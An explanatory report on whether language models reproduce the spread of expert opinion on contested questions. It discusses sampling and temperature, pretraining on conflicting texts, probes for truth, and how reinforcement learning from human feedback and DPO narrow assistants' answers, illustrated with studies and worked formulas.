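# Do language models reproduce the spread of expert opinion, or give confident answers when the evidence is split?

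## What would it mean for a model to reproduce the spread of expert opinion?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing by people who disagree about many things, including questions they have studied for decades. Users then ask the models about the same disputes, such as whether a drug is worth its side effects, whether a tax will reduce employment, or how dangerous AI might become. In this report, a question is *contested* when informed experts give materially different answers to it, and the *expert spread* is the distribution of answers within a defined group of experts. One common view is that models reflect the range of opinion in the writing they learned from. Another is that they give confident answers where the experts have none.

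"Reproducing" a spread of expert opinion can mean several things, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. One hundred toxicologists have reviewed the evidence on an industrial chemical. Sixty call it harmful, 30 call it safe and 10 are undecided. Someone asks a language model whether the chemical is harmful.

### How a model produces an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. They use the opening "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words for simplicity, the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program picks one of these, adds it to the text, computes a new set of probabilities for the next position, and carries on. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

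Now suppose the text so far is the question about the chemical, and the model gives 0.6 to "harmful", 0.3 to "safe" and 0.1 to "unclear". These probabilities match the panel exactly, but whether users' answers show the same split depends on how the program picks a word. Under *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable word, so every user reads "harmful". Under *sampling*, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so out of 1,000 users, about 600 read "harmful", 300 read "safe" and 100 read "unclear".

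Developers can also adjust a setting called *temperature*. The model gives each token a raw score, and the program divides these scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 would turn the 60/30/10 split into roughly 78/20/2, and a temperature of 0.1 would give "harmful" 99.9%. A temperature of 2 would flatten the split to about 47/33/19. The model itself is the same in each case, so the spread in its repeated answers depends on both the model and the temperature, and is hard to interpret without knowing both.

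Real answers are also longer than one word, which makes them harder to count. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) separates the probability of the next token, the probability of a complete phrase (the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens) and a probability that the model prints as text. These can differ. If a model prints "60% likely to be harmful" every time, the printed probability is 60%, but the probability of that sentence is close to 100%. And since "harmful", "toxic" and "not safe" all express one view, a researcher has to group the wordings before adding up their probabilities. Grouping works well enough for synonyms, but it is less clear where "probably harmful" should go. Wagner and Abend (2025) raise this difficulty in *Express Your Doubts*, using the phrase "probably heads" for a coin toss.

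### Base models and assistants

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a chatbot into four stages. In the first, *pretraining*, developers train a network to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, which produces a *base model*. The other three stages, together called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions with suitable responses, on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

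Given the question about the chemical, a base model continues the text, which might become a regulator's notice, a manufacturer's press release or an angry letter to a newspaper depending on how it begins, while an assistant answers the user. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that account is right, a base model could in principle continue the text as any of the 100 toxicologists, while a user of the assistant always talks to the same character. Many researchers report that variety falls in post-training. Much of the literature calls this loss, relative to a human group or to the model's own base version, "mode collapse"; a plainer word is *narrowing*.

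Companies do not release the base versions of their most capable systems, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) points out, so outsiders can directly compare the two kinds only for smaller, openly available models.

### Four places where the split could appear

Most literally, the spread would appear in **repeated answers from one model**. If researchers asked the same question 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, a model that reproduced the panel would answer "harmful" about 60 times, "safe" about 30 times and "undecided" about 10 times. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this *emulation*. The model answers each time as one individual respondent would, and the researcher adds up the answers to get the distribution. For base models, they wrote the beginning of an interview transcript and let the model supply the participant's reply. For assistants, they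 gave an instruction to simulate someone taking a survey. Another model then sorted the free-text replies into the survey's answer categories.

The split could instead appear **across different models**. Suppose ten companies each offer an assistant. Six of the assistants always answer "harmful", three always answer "safe", and one always declines to take a side. Together they reproduce the panel's split, but a user who consults only one of them won't see it.

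A more direct approach, called *estimation*, is to ask the model what share of experts hold each view. The question becomes "What share of toxicologists consider the chemical harmful?" rather than "Is the chemical harmful?", and a good answer is "60% harmful, 30% safe, 10% undecided". Grief-Albert and colleagues asked assistants for whole-number percentages that sum to 100, and had base models complete a sentence announcing the estimated distribution. Base models were better at emulation and assistants were generally better at estimation, which is one reason not to treat either task as a substitute for the other.

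Finally, the split could appear in **the wording of one answer**: "Most toxicologists who have reviewed this chemical consider it harmful, but a substantial minority consider it safe." Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it covers every reasonable answer to a question. The term refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A response can meet this definition without conveying how many experts hold each view. "Some experts say it is harmful and others say it is safe" would qualify, but it would leave many readers thinking that toxicologists are evenly divided. Presenting lopsided expert opinion this way is called *false balance*. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

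A model can reproduce the spread of opinion in one of these places and fail to in another, as happened in a study of medical decisions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 American physicians with 12 language models on 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each dilemma had two medically defensible recommendations. A language model had drafted the dilemmas from cases in the literature, and reviewing physicians chose which to keep and edited about half of those. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians. Each model answered every case ten times at temperature 1, and most models repeated a single recommendation of their own at least nine times in the great majority of cases. A model's answers didn't vary more on the cases that divided the physicians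 most, so the spread was missing from repeated answers. It was much less clearly missing across models, because the priorities inferred from their choices, such as how much weight each gave to a patient's autonomy, differed about as much between models as between physicians. The written answers usually discussed considerations on both sides before settling on one.

The meaning of this repetition is debatable. The researchers instructed each model to respond as an experienced physician, and an experienced physician who saw the same case ten times might well give the same advice each time. The study didn't measure this, because each of the 25 physicians answered each case only once. It does show that nobody could recover the physicians' disagreement by asking one of these models repeatedly. Ten draws from a 60/30/10 distribution would all be "harmful" only about once in 165 attempts.

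### Experts, texts and truth

When a model gives "harmful" a probability of 60%, the number could represent the share of experts who hold that view, the share of texts that state it, or the probability that it is true. In the toxicologist example, the share of experts is 60% by assumption, but the other two quantities could be very different.

Pretraining pushes a model to match how often claims appear in text, and what people write is a skewed sample of what they believe. Suppose that the 60 toxicologists who consider the chemical harmful have written two papers each, that the 30 who consider it safe have written five each, perhaps because a manufacturer pays for the research, and that the undecided have written nothing. Then only 120 of the 270 papers (44%) are on the harmful side, and a model that reproduced this literature perfectly would lean towards "safe". Wagner and Abend cite an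 earlier finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

The share of experts who hold a view can also differ from the probability that the view is true. Wagner and Abend give the example of flat-Earthers, who they take to be about 10% of American adults. A model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% probability for that reason. Toxicologists are better informed about chemicals than the general public is about most things, so their views are evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they reached those views. With the same split of opinion, the probability of harm could be well below 60% if all 60 rely on one animal study with a contaminated control group, because their agreement adds little to the study itself. It could be 95% if the 30 dissenters formed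 their view before a large, careful new trial.

Whether a model's answer counts as an error depends on what the user wanted to know. "95% likely to be harmful" is far from the share of toxicologists who think the chemical is harmful, but it may be exactly right as the probability that the chemical is harmful.

### Measuring spread and confidence

The table lists several measures researchers use and gives each a value from the example. The last two rows need more than one chemical, so they assume 100 chemicals with similarly divided panels, of which 60 eventually prove harmful. A *verdict* is a single answer that the model gives as its own, with or without a stated confidence.

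| Measure | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The average squared distance of answers from their mean, once each answer has a number | With harmful = 1, undecided = 0 and safe = −1, the panel's mean is 0.3 and its variance 0.81 |
| Entropy | How unpredictable the next answer is, in bits | 1.30 for the panel; 0 for a model that always answers "harmful"; 1.58 for an even three-way split |
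| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares: 0 if identical, 1 if they do not overlap | 0.40 between the panel and a model that always answers "harmful" |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right | The verdict "harmful, 60% confident" on all 100 chemicals is right 60 times, so it is calibrated |
| Expected calibration error | The average gap between confidence and accuracy | The verdict "harmful, 90% confident" on all 100 chemicals is also right 60 times, an error of 0.30 |

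A model's confidence varies from question to question. To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer gets which share, so a model that answered "safe" 60 times and "harmful" 30 times would have exactly the panel's entropy but the wrong majority. Total variation distance detects that error (the distance is 0.30), but it can favor uninformed answers. A model that splits its answers evenly over the three options, regardless of expert opinion, is 0.27 from the panel, closer than a model that always gives the majority view. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore report the score for an even split alongside their models' scores,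 as a baseline that a model with any real information about expert opinion should beat.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. Sorensen and colleagues describe a model as "well-calibrated" to a population when it is as likely to give each response as the members of that population are, a property they call *distributional pluralism*. Total variation distance can test this match. In the table, calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model could match the toxicologists perfectly and still be miscalibrated in this sense because the toxicologists are wrong. It could also give the same verdict every time, with zero entropy, and be calibrated because it attaches the right confidence to that verdict. Testing this second kind of calibration also requires known outcomes, which may be decades away on a contested question.

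### Mirrors and invented certainty

Pretraining gives one reason to expect models to reproduce the spread of expert opinion. A network that has learned to predict what toxicologists write must be able to continue the text of both a worried toxicologist and an unworried one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions who never picks a secret object and only gives answers that still fit some object. They suggest that a model similarly has a set of roles compatible with the conversation so far, rather than a single role, though they do not mean that the roles exist explicitly inside the model. On this view, sampling a model's answers repeatedly would show the spread of opinion. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, go further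 and argue that a model's probabilities *ought* to match the world where a natural distribution exists. For example, a prompt about a fair coin should give equal probabilities to heads and tails. The models they tested did poorly at this, and the order and choice of words changed the result.

Sorensen and colleagues concede, however, that distributional pluralism needs a target population, and that it is unclear who that should be for a general-purpose chatbot. For the chemical, it might be toxicologists, all scientists, or everyone who has posted about it online. Wagner and Abend object that sampling hides the plurality it is supposed to represent. In the example, 300 out of 1,000 users would read that the chemical is safe, with no sign that twice as many experts think otherwise. The 1,000 answers together would match the panel's split, but no user would see them all.

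One argument for calling the answer invented certainty is that a user sees the same fluent reply on every attempt, with no mention of the 40 toxicologists who do not call the chemical harmful. Chandak and colleagues are concerned about the effect at scale, because patients can get a second opinion from another physician, whereas a widely used model may repeat one pattern of advice to everyone who asks.

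Wagner and Abend accept the observation about repeated answers but reject much of what people infer from it. If the chance of harm is 60% for each of many such chemicals, a model that always answers "harmful" will be right 60% of the time. A model that randomly answers "harmful" 60% of the time and "not harmful" 40% of the time will be right only 52% of the time. A model whose task is to give the best answer should therefore give the same answer each time, and Wagner and Abend call it "a category error" to treat that consistency as a measure of the model's confidence. They would rather have the model state its probabilities outright, though they grant that the probabilities models state today are often poorly calibrated.

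This seems right but incomplete. An answer invents certainty when it states more confidence than the evidence supports, or when readers could not tell from its wording that toxicologists disagree. Repeating "harmful" 100 times does neither if each answer adds that the evidence is mixed and puts the chance of harm near 60%. The two views are also compatible. The same assistant could report a 60/30/10 split when a user asks what toxicologists think, and answer "Yes, it is harmful" when the user asks about the chemical.

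## What does a model learn from texts that contradict each other?

During pretraining, a program compares each of the model's predictions with the word that comes next and computes a penalty, the *log loss* (or cross-entropy). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, measured in nats. It is 0.105 nats if the model gave the word a probability of 90%, and 2.303 nats if the probability was 10%. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over the training data, including texts that contradict each other.

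### The cheapest prediction

Suppose the data contain 100 texts about a chemical that are identical except for the last word, which is "harmful" in 60 of them and "safe" in 40. If a model gives "harmful" a probability of *p* and "safe" the rest, its average loss is

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

Predicting "harmful" with probability *p* = 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.673 nats, compared with 0.984 at *p* = 0.9. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.405 nats on each of the 60 "harmful" texts but raises it by 1.386 nats on each of the 40 "safe" ones. The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), is zero, which is only at *p* = 0.6. For any other split, the minimum is likewise at the share of texts that say "harmful". Pretraining therefore does not reward a model for picking a side, and it penalizes overconfidence heavily.

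*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this argument from single words to meanings. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer whenever it is 70% confident. Training should make such an easy improvement, so base models should end up well calibrated. The paper presents this mechanism as a conjecture. It also predicts poor calibration where a model cannot tell, before it answers, how confident it will be.

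Real texts differ in ways that a model can use for prediction. Suppose 50 of the 100 texts are regulators' notices, 48 of which say "harmful", and the other 50 are manufacturers' press releases, 12 of which say "harmful". A model that ignores the source still has an average loss of 0.673 nats. A model that gives "harmful" a probability of 96% after a regulator's opening and 24% after a manufacturer's has an average loss of only 0.360 nats. Training therefore pushes a model to learn a separate spread for each kind of text it can recognize, and the spread it reproduces depends on how the prompt begins.

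### From the share of texts to the share of experts

A model that matches its training texts does not reproduce the spread of expert opinion when some experts write more than others, as in the previous section's example. If 70 of 100 toxicologists consider the chemical harmful and write one paper each, while the other 30 consider it safe and write five each, the minority supplies 150 of the 220 papers. A model with the lowest possible loss on these papers would assign "safe" a probability of about 68%.

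Copying can widen the gap. If ten of the minority's papers each lead to 20 news stories that repeat the finding, 350 of 420 texts (83%) are on the safe side. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, but they can easily miss a story that rewords a press release. Press coverage can also push the numbers towards an even split. If there are instead 500 news stories, each quoting one toxicologist from each side, 650 of 1,220 statements (53%) say "safe", and the false balance is already in the training data.

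Authors may also sound more certain in print than they are. If all 100 toxicologists privately put the chance of harm at 60%, each might write a paper concluding "harmful" because that is the likelier answer. A model that matches these papers would then put the chance of harm close to 100%. Authors preserve some of their doubt when they hedge, for example by writing "may be harmful."

### When one of the answers is wrong

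A model that only matched frequencies in its training text would give 50% probability each to a right and a wrong answer it had seen equally often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with mathematics, where the right answers are known. The main corpora contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice with a worked solution, once correct and once with an error. In the *random* condition, the errors followed no pattern. In the *coherent* condition, each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its errors.

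Krestnikov trained models from scratch on these corpora, then listed every wrong solution the error generator could have written for each problem. The main measure is the probability a model gives to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gives to the correct solution and all these wrong ones. A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, because the correct solution and one wrong solution each appeared once and the others never appeared. The table gives the results by model size, in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

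| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Pair accuracy, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned the correct solution nine percentage points more probability than frequency matching would. On a second corpus, built differently, a model of that size assigned it almost the same probability (59.4%). The smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong solutions they had never seen. In a related test on a corpus with no false rule, the smallest model assigned correct solutions a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

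No model in the table favored the correct solution over coherent errors. The scores fall slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. On problems where both solutions were the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The last column shows a flaw in a common test of this. *Pair accuracy* is the share of problems on which a model gives the correct solution a higher probability (averaged per token) than one wrong solution. If an error can take ten forms, a model that puts 50% on the correct solution and 5% on each wrong one gets a perfect score, even though half of its probability is on wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, about four times the nine points on the stricter measure.

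This flaw undermined the central experiment in the paper's first version, which used several competing false rules. Pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one false rule to 79.1% with two, but the correct solution's share barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%). Krestnikov now withdraws that experiment as evidence.

The title refers to a hypothesis about why models would prefer correct answers at all. Minimizing log loss is equivalent to compressing the data, and random errors are hard to compress because a model has to memorize each one, whereas a coherent false rule is as compact as the true one. If the hypothesis is right, false rules that take more information to store should lose more probability. Krestnikov varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, and the correct share at 86 million parameters fell from 55.6% to 51.3% instead of rising as predicted. The 55.6% is also puzzling,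 because a false rule with one constant is coherent, yet the model still favored the correct solution.

The predictability of the wrong solutions had a clearer effect. In models of 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9% when the wrong solutions were random and 43.4% when a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared. Even in the second case, the correct solution beat that wrong one by about 65 to 35. The saved data were not enough to determine whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the true one. Krestnikov therefore cites compression as a motivation for the work but does not claim to have measured it.

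The coherent condition is the more relevant one for contested questions. Toxicologists who consider a chemical safe usually have a consistent account of why, and their papers support one another, so their claims resemble a rule more than scattered mistakes. If the result carries over, pretraining would do little to favor the better account, and a model's preference would depend mostly on how much text supports each one. In the same experiments, when coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, models favored the wrong solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favored it in 90%. The flaw in pair accuracy does not affect these figures, since each problem had only one wrong solution. Models also failed to filter out a consistent falsehood in Wikipedia paragraphs where one place name always replaced another.

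But this extrapolates from small models and mostly from mathematics. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, and the paper makes no claims about commercial systems. A model can also give the correct answer for a simpler reason than a preference for truth. When errors are scattered, the correct answer may be the most probable single answer even if its probability is below half. Under greedy decoding, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems when trained with random errors, against 35.5% when trained with coherent errors.

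### Style, majorities and disputed facts

An earlier experiment held frequency equal and varied the style of the text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote biographies of 1,000 fictional people in two styles that gave conflicting facts. For example, a newspaper-style text might say that a woman was born in Nanjing, and a novel-style text that she was born in Paris. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five texts in each style for each person. They then used short, plain test sentences to count how often the model gave the higher probability to each style's version.

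The newspaper version won 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of those with social media. Scientific reports had similar advantages, and correctly spelled texts won 59.5% of comparisons with misspelled ones. The flaw in pair accuracy matters little in this design because each style supplied only one version of each fact. These preferences were modest, though, and varied a lot by type of fact. The newspaper version won 80.1% of comparisons with novels for birth dates and 55.0% for employers.

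The preference between newspapers and scientific reports was about even, at 50.3%. A model that prefers formal text could therefore favor experts over anonymous posters, but it would not favor a journal article over a newspaper that misreports it. The preference would also have little effect when two camps of experts both publish in journals.

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a text tend to accompany agreement with the rest of the training data, and favor texts with those features. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group more often than the other. The more lopsided the support, the more the model favored that group's version of other facts, for which there were no supporting texts. With the same method, equal support for newspapers and novels erased the model's preference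 for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. So a model may give extra weight to a camp that is in the majority on many questions, even on a question where the camps are evenly matched. The experiments further trained existing models on synthetic data, and the researchers lacked the computing resources to repeat them in pretraining.

Real disputes are messier than invented biographies. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, built 694 questions from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, using places where one editor changed a word and another changed it back. They removed edits by anonymous users, to limit vandalism, and changes that only swapped synonyms. Three assistants with 7 billion parameters each answered every question ten times. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and computed a score, *semantic entropy*, that is higher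 when the answers are more varied. (Their formula differs from the entropy in the previous section, so the numbers are not in bits.)

If models retain both sides of a dispute, their answers to disputed questions should have higher semantic entropy than their answers to questions about facts that never change. This was true of Llama 2 (18.97 against 17.71) and Mistral (12.42 against 11.49), but not Qwen2 (10.40 against 10.43). The support is weak, partly because the researchers conclude that semantic entropy reflects more than conflicting knowledge, such as words that often occur together. Wikipedia editors are also not a panel of experts, and two annotators who checked the questions agreed only moderately. The models were assistants, so post-training may have narrowed their answers.

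More recent work combines the two approaches. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For 1,000 of them, two biographies disagreed on one fact, such as where the person went to university. When asked for that fact, the models gave the second biography's version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people, about what one would expect if neither version had an advantage. A model can therefore appear decided on each question while its answers across many questions reflect an even split.

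The researchers compared these models with versions trained on only one biography per person. At each layer, they converted the network's intermediate state into the word it would predict at that point. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both versions' predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the predictions of the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain again, while those of the other version continued towards a single answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

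The answer a model didn't give was often still recoverable. Pham and colleagues could switch a model's answer in 84% to 99% of the synthetic cases by amplifying a few dozen components associated with the other version. The same intervention worked in only 48% to 78% of cases when they trained models on conflicting versions of the *DYNAMICQA* facts. They suggest this is because real facts are already scattered through the pretraining data in ways that nobody controlled. They also looked for a single mechanism for handling all conflicts and did not find one, though they consider their search too coarse to rule one out.

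Neither this study nor Krestnikov's repeats the experiment on style. The closest recent result concerns sources that a model reads while answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models favored information from institutions over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating information from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

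### What is represented inside the model

A model's internal state might contain information that its answers don't show. To look for it, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the numbers inside the network (its activations) as the network processes statements labeled true or false. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones.

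The meaning of "true" in such a result is less obvious. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation in which it means the version that appears most often in the training data. The explanation starts from the idea that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a set of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that has just processed a false statement can therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence that the next one will be correct.

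To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models memorized the correct facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. A probe could not separate true pairs from false ones until about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the models became less confident in a memorized fact after a false statement. In Llama 3, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, which is consistent with this account. The researchers present this as one of several possible mechanisms.

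If this account is right, a probe for "truth" could label as true the claims of whichever side of a scientific dispute has produced more text. In the example of the 220 papers, that would be the side supported by 30 of the 100 toxicologists. The experiments did not include disputed claims, so this is only an implication of the theory.

Most probes have only two classes, true and false, so they can't label a statement as disputed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe with a third class, "neither". They define a statement as "neither" when the model's internal knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation, and they name contested claims as one example. Across 16 open models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings, they found a signal for "neither" that differed from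 the signals for true and false. Two-class probes often confidently labeled the "neither" statements true or false.

However, "neither" in these experiments covers only unsupported claims. Every statement in that class is about something the researchers invented so that no model could have learned about it, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. A contested claim is close to the opposite case, because a model may have processed thousands of texts on each side. The definition also doesn't settle how to classify such a claim. If a model gives 60% support to "the chemical is harmful", the statement counts as true with a threshold of 0.5 and as "neither" with a threshold of 0.7. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they still need to check how their probe handles ambiguous facts, and suggest using texts that reflect human uncertainty.

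Even a successful probe is limited evidence about what a model does. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct questions on two older models. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, by less than 1 percentage point on one set and more than 20 on another. Much of their advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, which would suggest that the model "knew" the truth and said something else, were common in only one of the three sets. The researchers also warn that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

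Changing the activations and observing the output is a stronger test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along the direction their probe associated with truth, which changed the probability of correct words more than the probability of random words. This is evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, at least for simple facts about cities, medicines and words.

Researchers train probes on labeled claims, but a disputed claim has no agreed label, and better probes cannot fix that. A score halfway between true and false is also ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may be reading it poorly. Claims for which the share of experts who agree is known would be a better test. A probe that detects disagreement should distinguish a claim that splits toxicologists 60 to 40 from one that nearly all of them accept and from one about a chemical that does not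 exist. None of these probing studies included such claims.

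## Why does training a model as an assistant narrow its answers?

Pretraining penalizes a model for picking a side when its training texts disagree, yet most of the assistants that Chandak and colleagues tested on medical dilemmas gave the same recommendation nearly every time. Post-training is the likely cause, and each of its stages can reduce variety for different reasons.

### Example answers

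*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example answers, using the same log loss as pretraining. The model would therefore match the split again if developers supplied many conflicting answers to one question, but they rarely do. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that with a single answer per prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

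A model cannot memorize millions of answers, so in practice the spread it learns depends on how much the examples vary as a group. Examples from people who follow the same guidelines, or from a single older model, will vary much less than the pretraining data.

### From raters' choices to rewards

Next, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefer the answer "harmful" to the answer "safe". The standard method assumes that the score for "harmful" minus the score for "safe", *r*₁ − *r*₂, equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 60% of raters prefer "harmful", the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

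In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With no other constraint, the model scores best by giving the top-scoring answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a 51% majority for an answer is enough to produce this result. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a number β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the starting ones.

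With two answers, let *s* be the starting probability of "harmful" and *q* its probability after training. Training then maximizes

*q* *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₂ − β [*q* ln(*q*/*s*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*))].

The maximum is where the slope with respect to *q* is zero, which gives

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β.

Replacing the reward gap with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and taking exponentials gives

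*q*/(1 − *q*) = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β).

So the trained odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The result also holds for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer if the starting odds were even.

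| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the two columns on the right are the realistic ones. The minority's answer never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, under a KL penalty, every answer that starts with a nonzero probability still has one at the optimum. But with an 80% majority and a β of 0.1, only about one user in a million would see the minority's answer.

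### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes an ideal optimum, in which the reward model is accurate, the network can represent any set of probabilities, and training continues until nothing more can be gained. Real training may not even move the model toward that optimum. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that several common implementations of the KL penalty push the model in the wrong direction on average, and that one of them has an average effect of zero. A published value of β is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular assistant's answers have narrowed.

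The raters are also not toxicologists, and they may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more polite or better organized. If 60% of them prefer an answer that explains the disagreement to one that takes a side, the same formula makes nearly every answer explain the disagreement. The formula predicts uniform answers, which will be overconfident only if raters prefer confident ones.

Some of this sharpening is useful. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Where disagreement is random error, exaggerating the majority's preference cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would. But the training data don't show whether a rater was careless or had a good reason to disagree.

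Slocum and colleagues found the predicted loss of calibration in practice. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, trained it further with DPO, and compared the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options with its accuracy on two sets of factual questions. The model was clearly less well calibrated after DPO than before.

### The reward or the penalty?

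Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty. One part of the penalty keeps answers close to what the starting model would produce, and the other rewards variety. A single weight, β, controls both parts, so developers who lower β to let the model change more also remove most of the reward for variety. They propose giving each part its own weight.

Xiao and colleagues also blame the penalty, but because of the starting model. Even with a perfect reward model, training would not in general reproduce the preferences that model contains, because the starting odds remain in the formula. If the model starts at 70/30 for "harmful" and raters split 60/40, even with a β of 1 the trained model answers "harmful" 78% of the time. In extreme cases the minority's answer almost disappears, which they call "preference collapse". They argue that stopping training early can't fully correct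 this, because the target itself is biased.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames reward maximization and says the KL penalty only opposes it. The formula supports this account of the penalty's effect, since raising β moves the model back towards its starting odds and removing the penalty moves it all the way to the top-scoring answer. The KL penalty is at fault only in comparison with a better-designed one, the comparison Slocum and Xiao and their colleagues make.

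A broader argument needs no raters at all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, allow the reward to come from any source, including a program that checks mathematical answers. They identify two ways in which variety can be missing at the optimum:

- **Unequal rewards.** Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. A gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 1.1 when β is 0.1, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.001.
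- **Equal rewards.** If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, whatever the value of β. Two correct proofs that start at 95/5 stay at 95/5.

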